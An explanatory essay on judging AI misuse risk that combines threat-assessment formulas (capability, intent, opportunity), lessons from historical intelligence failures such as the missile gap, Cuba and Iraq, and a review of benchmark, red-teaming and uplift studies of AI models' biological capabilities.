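# Capability and realized threat in assessing the misuse of AI

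## What a threat assessment combines: capability, intent and opportunity

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, defrauding pensioners or, at the extreme, making a weapon. The companies that build the most capable models test models for this risk, and so do some governments. They give the model problems that an attacker would have to solve, or they give volunteers access to the model and see how far the volunteers get. Threat assessment is the broader practice of judging who might attack what, by what means and with what probability. Armies, intelligence agencies and insurers were doing it long before chatbots existed.

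When a new model passes a test of a dangerous capability that its predecessor failed, the score alone doesn't show how much more danger the world is in. The danger may hardly increase if the people who want to do that particular harm already know how, or if almost nobody wants to do it. It may increase a great deal if many people want to do it and only a lack of skill was holding them back.

People who argue about risk often mean different quantities by it, so the terms need to be defined first. RAND, an American policy institute, encountered this problem in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a study of how the US government should divide counterterrorism money among cities. Some people called a city high-risk because terrorists were known to favor it, others because its infrastructure was weak, and others because an attack there would kill more people.

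### The terms

Capability is what an actor, or a model in an actor's hands, is able to do. In an imaginary attack on a hospital's records system, a network engineer who could get into the records has the capability even if she has never thought of doing so. Intent is the willingness to cause a given harm. A patient's furious relative may have strong intent but not know where to start. Opportunity is access to the targets, materials and time that an attack needs. The engineer lacks it if the hospital keeps its records on machines she cannot reach. The *Risk Lexicon* of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) would class the relative as an "adversary", who becomes a "threat" only on acquiring the capability as well.

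Vulnerability and consequence describe the target. Vulnerability is the probability that a launched attack does damage. It is high if the hospital runs old software. Consequence is the size of the damage, perhaps three days of canceled operations.

Uplift is how much better an actor does with the model than with only the other tools available. If 20 of 100 novices can finish a task with a search engine and textbooks, and 30 of 100 can finish it when they also have the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Reporting only the 30 would overstate the model's effect, because 20 could finish without it. Realized threat is harm that someone has attempted or done in the world, such as an attack that leaves a ransom note on a hospital's screens. It does not include test results, such as a model's perfect score on a break-in exercise.

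### Singer's formula and the NIST scales

Defense analysts have long worked with the adage that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, where it reads:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because Singer multiplied capability by intent, the perceived threat is zero if either term is zero. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but nobody in Washington plans for a British attack because they see no intent to launch one. Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Soviet threat eventually ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

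The formula describes perceived threat, because its terms are estimates. It multiplies them, so errors compound. An analyst who overrates both capability and intent threefold overrates the threat ninefold. Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated each term. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, calls the chance that a hostile state will hold back "half the threat equation" and argues that analysts tend to estimate it from leaders' belligerent speeches, which may be meant for a domestic audience.

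Singer gave his terms no units. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2012 for organizations protecting computer systems, supplies some. Analysts rate each attacker on three five-step scales, with numbers from 0 to 100 alongside the words. Three of the five steps give the idea:

| Scale | Very low (0–4) | Moderate (21–79) | Very high (96–100) |
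|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Enough of each for multiple successful attacks | Very sophisticated expertise, ample resources, and the means to create opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks |
| Intent | Wants to disrupt or deface systems; does not care about detection | Wants specific sensitive information, or to disrupt systems from a foothold inside; tries to limit detection | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function; cares about secrecy only as far as the goal requires |
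| Targeting | May have no particular target | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organizations | Uses reconnaissance and earlier attacks to pursue one organization, its staff and its suppliers |

NIST's capability scale includes opportunity. The intent scale covers only people who already intend to attack, and measures how ambitious and stealthy they are. Its lowest level describes a vandal, and no level describes someone with no wish to attack, so an intent score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of an attack.

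NIST assesses the likelihood of an attack in a separate step. It does not expect an attack if the adversary knows it lacks the capability, does not expect to achieve its aim, or is not targeting the organization. The adversary's knowledge of its own capability is important for AI, because a model that wrongly persuades a novice he is ready may lead him to attempt an attack he still lacks the capability to carry out.

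How to combine the chance that someone starts an attack with the chance that it does damage, NIST leaves to the organization. It may take the larger of the two, the smaller, or a weighted average. It may also look only at whether an attack would work, on the assumption that adversaries will start any attack that could. This last rule is the one people apply, usually without stating it, when they read a test result as a measure of danger. A cautious organization may have reasons to adopt it, but it is a decision about how much caution to exercise and contains no information about attackers. (The average is odder still. With equal weights, an attack that is certain to work and that nobody would ever start scores 50 out of 100.)

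### Why the terms multiply

RAND gives the cleanest justification for multiplying, because it defines each term as a probability or an average that takes the previous term as given:

Risk = P(attack occurs) × P(damage, given an attack) × expected size of the damage, given a damaging attack

RAND calls the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Suppose a certain kind of attack on a certain target has a 2% chance of occurring in a year, a 25% chance of doing damage if it occurs, and injures 400 people on average when it does damage. The risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × 400, or 2 expected injuries a year. The calculation multiplies the factors because an attack can injure people only if it occurs and then does damage. Adding them would give a positive risk even if one of those steps were impossible.

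Some of the three factors are harder to estimate than others. Engineers can study whether a given attack would work, and they have good models of what explosions and chemical releases do. For threat, RAND had intelligence, history and expert opinion, which it thought supported "only crude estimates". This is a problem for assessing AI misuse, because tests of AI models improve the estimate of capability, which was already easier to study. If intent is known only to within a factor of 100, measuring capability twice as precisely barely narrows the combined estimate.

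### One adversary or a million strangers

Intent has two meanings in this literature, and the DHS lexicon includes both. It defines intent as a state of mind or desire, but notes that in estimates of terrorist attacks the word often refers to the likelihood that an adversary will attempt a particular attack.

The first meaning suits a single known adversary, such as a hostile government. Its intent is a decision that identifiable people will or won't make, and an analyst can ask questions about them. Stigler's checklist, for example, covers whether the state is posturing, whether it fears an attack itself, what losses it would bear, and whether it recognizes that it is vulnerable to retaliation. The answers can change overnight, including in response to a threat or a treaty.

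None of those questions can be put to the users of a widely available AI model. Nobody knows who the dangerous ones are, and there may be none this year. For a large population, intent is a rate: the share of capable people who try in a year. The expected number of successful attacks is then

successes per year = population × share who are capable × share of those who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed

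Suppose 1% of a population of 1,000,000, or 10,000 people, are capable of a particular attack. If 1 in 10,000 of them tries each year, there will be one attempt a year, and if half of attempts succeed, there will be one success every two years on average. Opportunity affects both the attempt rate and the success rate rather than being a separate factor, because people without access to a target either do not try or try and fail. More detailed models, such as those for bioterrorism, divide the process into more steps.

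These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the third, one person in 10,000, which nobody can find by examining the model. If the rate were one in a million, the same population with the same skills would produce one success every 200 years.

### How the terms move together

Now suppose a new model doubles the number of capable people, from 10,000 to 20,000. It is tempting to say that attacks double. They do if the newcomers are as inclined to attack as the people who were capable before, and as good at it. Otherwise they do not:

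| The 10,000 newcomers | Attempts per year | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally inclined, equally successful | 2 | 1 |
| One-tenth as inclined, equally successful | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Equally inclined, but succeed only 20% of the time | 2 | 0.7 |
| Five times as inclined, equally successful | 6 | 3 |

There are reasonable arguments for both the second row and the fourth. People who badly wanted to do the harm already had a reason to learn how, so those who become capable only because a tool made it easy may have little desire to do it. But years of training in a demanding field tend to leave people with a career, colleagues and something to lose, and newcomers have skipped that training. Testing the model cannot show which effect is larger, because that depends on the people who use it.

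An easier attack can also tempt people who were already capable but hadn't thought it worth the trouble. So a model can change three terms of the formula at once. If it raises the capable share, the share who try and the success rate by half each, successes go up by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. An analyst who adjusted only the capable share would have predicted an increase by a factor of 1.5.

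Defenders and attackers also react to each other. When a target becomes harder to attack, some attackers change their plans to get around the defense. NIST calls this threat shifting. According to DHS, when an event involves human choice, its probability may depend on how much damage it would do, since the damage may be the attacker's goal.

Researchers disagree about how much this should count against the formula. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that methods based on the product can misdirect spending on protection. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) finds the three components a suitable way to break risk down, but expresses risk as a function of them, which need not be a simple product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the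 product to AI, suggesting that AI may raise all three terms, but cautions that the formula is a heuristic because threat actors adapt.

Multiplying the factors is valid as long as each one is conditional on the one before, but multiplying averages taken from different groups of people can give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of the 10,000 capable people in the earlier example are novices who succeed one time in ten, and half are professionals who succeed nine times in ten. The average success rate is 50%, so with one attempt expected a year, multiplying the averages gives 0.5 expected successes a year. The correct figure is 0.1 if only novices make attempts and 0.9 if only professionals do. The calculation should therefore use the success rate of the people who try, which may differ from the rate that a laboratory trial measures among its volunteers.

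### Revising an estimate

Estimates like these have to change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to change them. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which college students judged such odds after successive draws of poker chips, to compare their judgments with Bayes' rule. A simple version would have one bag with 70 red chips and 30 blue, and another with 30 red and 70 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws a red chip. A red chip is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as probable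 if the bag is the first one, so the even prior odds become 7 to 3, a 70% chance that it is the first bag.

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by Zlotnick, treats warning of war as the same kind of problem, with imminent attack as one bag and no imminent attack as the other. The test for dangerous capability can be treated this way too. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 1 in 100 models of a certain kind will be used in a serious attack within a year, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that 90% of those models pass the test, as do 60% of the others. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 10/40, or 0.25, and lowers the probability to about 0.25%. On these numbers a fail is more informative than a pass, because an attack that depends on the model needs a capable one, while most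 of the capable models never have a user who wants to attack.

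## How intelligence agencies have misjudged capability and intent

Intelligence agencies have long had to estimate capability and intent, and governments have investigated and declassified enough of the failures for outsiders to follow the reasoning. Grabo, who spent 30 years working on strategic warning for the US Department of Defense, points out in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that successes often go unnoticed because it is rarely possible to prove that a warning prevented a disaster. The record is therefore weighted toward failures, which can show how estimates go wrong but not how often they do.

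### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American analysts spent the next four years trying to estimate how many it would deploy. They could track test flights by radar, and U-2 spy planes photographed the test site, but nobody had seen an ICBM at an operational base. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in February 1959 that mass production was under way.

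A November 1957 forecast projected 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode by Bird and Bird, reprints journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the number's origin. The agencies had earlier expected 500 long-range bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to ICBMs. By 1958 its analysts were supporting the figure by estimating the floor space of Soviet missile factories and calculating how many missiles would result if the Soviets used that space as efficiently as possible.

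The forecast of February 1960 was more careful. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (National Intelligence Estimate 11-8-59), whose conclusions the State Department has published, calculated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. It ruled out the largest program because there was no sign of a crash effort. Instead, it projected a force large enough to deter an American attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent, which meant 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought that the Soviets wanted outright superiority and would have 880 by mid-1964.

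By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the country, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies then issued a new estimate, available in the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Here it is beside the forecast:

| Soviet missiles on launchers | Forecast for mid-1961, made in February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 |
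|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 140–200 | 10–25 |
| Medium-range missiles | 250 | 250–300 |

The ICBM forecast was at least five times too high. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviets deployed their first ICBM at only one operational location, which implies that the true number was a handful. The forecast for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, was about right, so general alarmism about Soviet missiles cannot fully explain the error.

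The first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. American analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few, although Soviet industry could have built hundreds, and to press on with a smaller successor. Earlier forecasters had combined what the Soviets could build with a guess about what Soviet planners ought to want, and treated the result as the Soviet plan.

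Some contrary evidence was available early. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had flown only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, knew that his firm needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile reliable, so he concluded that the CIA must be missing Soviet tests. The CIA looked for them, found none, and slowly accepted that the forecast was wrong. According to the State Department's text of the next *National Intelligence Estimate*, from later in 1960, analysts had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify a single operational launch site.

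Still, they had searched only a small part of a very large country, and Bird and Bird describe the problem as proving a negative. The Army and Navy came closest in 1960, estimating about 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961. But by Kaplan's account hardly anyone took their low numbers seriously, partly because both services competed with the Air Force for money and would gain from a small Soviet missile force.

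### Cuba in 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships carried large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. American analysts knew about the buildup, including the anti-aircraft missiles. On 19 September they issued a special estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, which considered whether nuclear missiles might follow. They saw that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a military advantage but judged it unlikely to put them there. As far as they knew, Moscow had never based such missiles on foreign soil, and doing so in Cuba would carry a much greater risk than it had accepted before.

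The first missiles were arriving in Cuba at about that time, and a U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October. The missiles were medium-range and could reach American cities from Cuba. A year earlier, the agencies had correctly estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of this type.

The estimate of Soviet capability was largely sound. The analysts inferred intent from past conduct and assumed that Khrushchev would see the risk as they did, but he hoped to finish installing the missiles in Cuba before Washington noticed. Grabo notes that the Soviets aimed for maximum secrecy and that any political hints were ambiguous. The clues were also split between two groups of analysts, one following Soviet policy on Berlin and the other Latin America, and for most of the year neither connected Moscow's odd behavior with Cuba.

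The analysts' reasoning was defensible, because a lack of precedent is usually a good reason to expect that a state won't do something, and one surprise does not prove that the odds were wrong. But John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected missiles since August because he reasoned from the equipment instead of the precedent. He asked what the new anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect, and he thought the most likely answer was nuclear missiles.

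### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence could see Egypt's army but had discounted an attack. *The making of an intelligence failure*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay by David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the reasoning of the head of Israeli military intelligence. He believed Egypt and Syria could not defeat Israel without new fighters and air defenses from the Soviet Union, and there was no sign of such deliveries, so he concluded that they would not attack.

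Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew this too and was not trying to defeat Israel. According to Omand, the attackers wanted to retake land they had lost in 1967, the Sinai for Egypt and the Golan Heights for Syria, so that they could negotiate from a better position. That took less equipment than a total victory would have. Israel had accurately judged its enemies' capability for total victory, but that judgment did not apply to the more limited war Sadat had planned.

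Egypt had also mobilized and demobilized its reserves repeatedly so that another mobilization would look routine. This made mobilization weaker evidence of an attack. If Egypt mobilizes about as often when it has no plan to attack as when it has one, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and a mobilization should hardly change an analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack. American analysts did no better than the Israelis. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the official US review, which called the Americans' analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

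Omand, relying on Israeli media, writes that before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli military intelligence had seen Hamas fighters training and scouting, and the army had obtained an attack plan. More senior people took this for posturing, meant to keep up Hamas's morale and unsettle the Israeli army. They believed that Hamas had neither the capability nor the intent for a major attack. Those two beliefs can reinforce each other. People who think Hamas cannot carry out a plan will conclude that the plan is for show, and they then have little reason to check whether Hamas could carry it out. Omand suspects that the cabinet also failed, because its policy toward Gaza did not allow for the possibility that the worst could happen.

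### Iraq in 2002

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies overestimated the country's weapons capability. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and in the 1990s his government had lied to United Nations inspectors about a biological weapons program. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles because Iraq had destroyed them years earlier.

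The agencies had good evidence of Iraq's past intent but very little evidence of present weapons, and they explained the lack of evidence by Iraq's skill at hiding things. By Kaplan's account, US Strategic Air Command officers had argued the same way during the missile gap, giving briefings about Soviet ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Although states do conceal weapons, a search is always somewhat more likely to fail if there is nothing to find, so each failed search should lower the estimated likelihood that the weapons exist, at least slightly. If analysts instead treat each failure as further proof of concealment, no search can count against their estimate.

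Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. It reached American analysts in about a hundred separate reports. Grabo had described this hazard in 1987 as "false confirmation," in which information that seems to come from independent sources has a single origin.

Counting one source's story as several independent reports can greatly inflate an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory exists, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then receives three reports, each three times as likely if the laboratory exists as if it does not. If the reports are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 27, to 3 to 1, or 75%. If all three repeat the same man's story, the odds rise only by a factor of 3, to 1 to 3, or 25%.

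In *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, Cooper (2005) draws on his work for the presidential commission that investigated the Iraq intelligence. He attributes the most serious failures more to habits of analysis inside the agencies than to weak collection or bad organization. This explanation fits Iraq, where analysts could have asked where the reports came from, better than it fits the missile gap. Better argument narrowed the disagreement over the missile gap only a little, and satellite photographs were needed to end it.

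### Ukraine in 2022

Russia massed troops around Ukraine in 2021 and early 2022. It disguised its preparations as exercises (Hoover Institution, 2026), but American and British agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin meant to invade. Before the invasion began on 24 February 2022, their governments took the unusual step of publishing much of the intelligence, including Russian plans for staged provocations and the likely timing of the attack.

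Omand writes that French and German officials had not fully accepted the warnings, and neither had Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later explained that his country's services had expected conquering Ukraine to be enormously costly and had thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but Putin's decision depended on what he believed it would be. Omand suggests that Putin's security service, the FSB, had failed to tell him how fiercely Ukrainians would resist, because he would have been angry to hear it. An attacker who overestimates his own capability may attempt something that a well-informed one would not.

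American intelligence agencies correctly judged that Russia intended to invade Ukraine in 2022, but they misjudged its military capability. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. The Russian army stalled outside the city and withdrew from northern Ukraine in about five weeks. The agencies had a good picture of how many troops and vehicles Russia had assembled, but they misjudged its supply system, its leadership and the strength of the resistance, which are all hard to assess from photographs. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings should be graded on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. This warning belongs somewhere in the middle.

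### The capabilities-only rule

According to an old military maxim, intelligence officers should judge what an enemy can do and not try to judge what he intends. The maxim comes from the needs of commanders in the field, and Korea is the best case for it. In the autumn of 1950 China had a large army in Manchuria and had warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would enter the war if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. American leaders believed that China did not intend to intervene, and their troops pushed north without preparing defenses against a Chinese attack. The Chinese offensive in late November came close to destroying them. A commander who planned against China's capability would have halted or dug in.

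The argument for the rule has four premises: intent is hidden, intent can change fast, capability changes slowly, and a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. If all four are true, an estimate of capability will rest on better evidence than an estimate of intent, stay valid for longer, and err in the less harmful direction.

States can hide both intent and capability. Khrushchev hid his plan for Cuba, and Sadat hid his for the Sinai. The Soviet Union ran a vast germ-weapons program, Biopreparat, under civilian cover, and the missile gap was a four-year argument about hardware that nobody could see. But intent is not always secret. Grabo recalls that the Soviet Union openly showed its alarm at the reforms in Czechoslovakia before it invaded in 1968, and in 2022 the Americans and British knew Putin's intent better than they knew what his army could do.

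The premise about speed of change holds up better. Omand borrows a distinction from R. V. Jones, who founded British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, between secrets, which a good enough spy could in principle obtain, and mysteries, for which the facts do not exist yet. A ruler with an army on his neighbor's border may not have decided whether to order it across, and no source can report a decision he has not made. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved up to the border in May. But most governments keep doing what they have been doing, and analysts constantly rely on this when they leave an ally's arsenal off the list of threats. An agency that refused to judge intent at all would have to include that arsenal.

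Analysts can misjudge military capability even when it changes slowly, as it does for armies and missile bases, which take years to build. Soviet ICBM strength stayed low and barely changed from early 1960 to September 1961, but the American estimate for 1961 fell from at least 140 to at most 25.

The 1973 war also exposed a logical difficulty in assessing capability without considering intent. Egypt could not defeat Israel, but it could cross the Suez Canal, so whether it was "capable" depended on what it wanted to do. Analysts who refuse to consider intent still have to measure capability against some goal, and they may choose one without noticing.

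Israel suffered terribly after failing to anticipate attacks in 1973 and 2023, but false alarms have had serious consequences too. Alarm at Soviet missiles and satellites led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at the same time. The false alarm over Iraq helped to start a war, which Stigler holds mainly responsible for the rise of several terrorist groups, including the Islamic State.

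Stigler even questions the American response to the missiles in Cuba, which were real. President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even", yet the Soviet stockpile later grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 without a war. Nobody in 1962 could have known that, and the absence of a war does not prove that the odds were good. Still, the response to a threat can be riskier than the threat itself. Acting on capability alone is sound when the response takes little effort and is easy to reverse, like digging trenches in Korea, but unsound when the response is an invasion.

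False alarms also make later warnings harder to believe. Omand describes intelligence chiefs who hesitate to pass on a warning because they fear raising a false alarm. Egypt took advantage of the same weakness by mobilizing repeatedly.

Grabo accepts part of the rule. She writes that the priority in a crisis is to find out how strong and how ready the other side's forces are, and adds that analysts have often grossly misjudged this. But she calls the political context "the crucial determinant of the adversary's intention", and thinks a warning has to combine the military and political evidence. Her main reason is that a buildup is evidence of intent. Governments do not normally make sudden, massive and disruptive military preparations in a crisis unless they are ready to use force, so a buildup well beyond any defensive need makes an attack probable. Warning analysts' lists of indicators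 are based on the same reasoning.

In effect, she argues that a large buildup has a high likelihood ratio, because it is expensive and few governments without hostile plans would pay for it. Analysts using this reasoning would have been right about Korea, 1973 and February 2022, but wrong in the spring of 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and did not invade. The reasoning could not have helped with the missile gap, because the agencies disagreed about whether there was a buildup at all.

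### What leaders and agencies look at

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people actually use to judge intent. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union as relations collapsed, and Ronald Reagan's second term, as the Cold War was ending. She compared three theories of how observers infer intent. They might rely on changes in military strength. They might look for actions with serious consequences for the state taking them, such as an invasion or a binding treaty, because statements are easy to make insincerely. Or they might focus on whatever their own beliefs or their organization's expertise led them to notice.

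The third theory did best. Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers drew conclusions from Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could give whether or not he meant them. Reagan came to believe Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the context of their meetings. Leaders also interpreted the same action differently, even when it required real sacrifice from the state taking it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's view of Soviet intentions, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, never accepted Gorbachev's concessions as a sign of better intentions.

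Intelligence agencies looked mainly at weapons. The British Chiefs of Staff repeatedly judged the danger of war from the pace of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The British military attaché in Berlin also reasoned from readiness, and in November 1938 he predicted that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939. This method could lead to either prediction, depending on how ready the analyst thought Germany needed to be.

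Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in the American estimates that the analysts did not always notice. They assumed something about Soviet intentions in order to project Soviet forces, then used the projected forces as evidence of Soviet intentions. The 1960 missile forecast had already taken the first of these steps by starting from assumed Soviet goals.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whether the leaders or the agencies were right more often, and all three of her cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Still, her explanation for the agencies' habits weakens the case for the capabilities-only rule. She argues that they emphasized weapons because weapons were what they could count and knew best. Their decades of doing so are therefore poor evidence that weapons are the best guide to intent.

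### From states to the users of AI models

Several of these errors have close counterparts in the assessment of AI misuse. A forecaster who infers a number of attacks from a model's test score is repeating the missile-gap inference, using a benchmark instead of factory floor space. Someone who says that criminals won't use AI for a certain attack because they never have is repeating the reasoning in the Cuba estimate. An assessment that asks only whether a model could take a novice all the way to a weapon of mass destruction may overlook people who would settle for less, as Sadat did. An assessment that counts ten news stories about one incident as ten separate reports overstates the evidence.

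Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that technical staff may rely on benchmark scores, which they can count, for the same reason the Chiefs of Staff relied on counts of German divisions. They also suggest that ministers and executives may be moved more by a striking demonstration or a single alarming story.

Other parts of the record do not apply to AI misuse. Analysts knew to watch Moscow, Cairo and Baghdad, but they cannot identify the dangerous users of an AI model in advance. Omand considers it extraordinarily hard to warn of attacks by lone individuals, because a person with extreme views may show no sign before deciding on violence, and a change in personal circumstances or a burst of propaganda can quickly prompt that decision. Groups preparing complicated attacks are easier to detect because they have more to do beforehand.

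AI capability can also spread faster than missile capability. A government that wants 200 ICBMs needs factories, test ranges and launch sites, which rivals have years to notice. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, gives its capabilities to everyone with suitable hardware on the same day and cannot recall them. In that case, the premise that capability changes slowly is false. This matters for AI developers that tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which is a version of the capabilities-only rule. They may have to assess a model's capabilities before releasing it, because there may be no time to prepare afterward.

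Grabo's argument that a buildup reveals intent also fails for access to AI models. It works for armies because an unusual mobilization is expensive and has few innocent explanations. Access to a capable AI model costs little or nothing, and people get it to write software, do homework or draft letters. Someone planning an attack is about as likely to have access as someone who isn't, so the likelihood ratio for access is close to 1. Evidence of intent has to come from what people do with the model or from steps they take elsewhere.

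Private companies hold much of the evidence about how people misuse AI. During the missile gap, the US government could check the Air Force's claims against photographs from CIA satellites. Outsiders have no comparable way to check what an AI developer reports about its users. Each developer sees only its own service, and there may be no record at all when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. A company may also gain from looking vigilant or from making its product look harmless. Those interests are a reason to ask for the underlying evidence, but not to assume that the company is wrong. The Army and Navy had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and their low estimates proved closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

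Analysts of AI misuse have one advantage over analysts of hostile states. A state makes a decision like Khrushchev's once, so an analyst cannot learn from repeated observation how often it goes one way. Among millions of users, intent can be expressed as a rate, and for a common crime such as fraud, a developer can estimate part of that rate by counting attempts on its own service. For an attack that nobody has yet tried, there is nothing to count, and the analyst has the same problem as the analysts who assessed Soviet intentions in Cuba, who had to judge a move for which they knew of no precedent.

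## What laboratory tests of AI models show about misuse

Most of the evidence about attacks that nobody has yet attempted with AI comes from tests. In the simplest tests, researchers ask a model questions. In others, experts judge the model's advice, volunteers use the model for desk-based or laboratory tasks, or the model attacks a computer system. More realistic tests require fewer assumptions about what would happen in a real attack.

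### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers. Its 322 questions are about virus experiments that have gone wrong, and are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that virologists with internet access score 22% on questions in their own specialties. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists, according to an essay by the researcher Luca Righetti for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

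Predicting harm from a high score means assuming that an untrained person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, and be able to carry out a right one by hand in a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies, conclude that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk but that a high score is ambiguous. Benchmarks were therefore most useful while models did badly on them. By June 2025, models had passed the expert level on most of the published benchmarks.

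Some benchmarks are also more artificial than the work they represent. In one part of LAB-Bench, a test of research skills in biology, the model has to find an error inserted for the test into a published laboratory procedure. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how much its advice would help. Unlike a multiple-choice test, this method lets them follow up on a vague answer or examine a whole plan. But the result is their opinion of what someone else could achieve with the advice.

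Anthropic uses such opinions to place its models on a scale. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, released in 2026, was at CB-1 and fell short of CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the CB-2 verdict depended mostly on human testers. Fewer than ten of them may have been experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Those three may well be right, but with so few testers, replacing one could change the verdict.

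### Trials at a desk

A controlled trial measures uplift by comparing people with and without access to the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 57 biology novices and eight benchmarks. Ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

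In the study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, which is between three and four times as high. The study reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test about human pathogens, the novices' average score rose from 10% to 41%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that experts scored without AI.

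The one exception was a long virology design problem, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this took away the AI users' advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from AI helping people find the right information. But some models refused to help with this problem, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

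Models working alone often beat novices who had models to help them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%, perhaps partly because some novices did not trust the models' correct answers enough. A model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of what a person using it would score.

A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. Questions on the web can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out, which inflates its score. Having the questions online could inflate or reduce the measured uplift, because people without AI can find the same pages.

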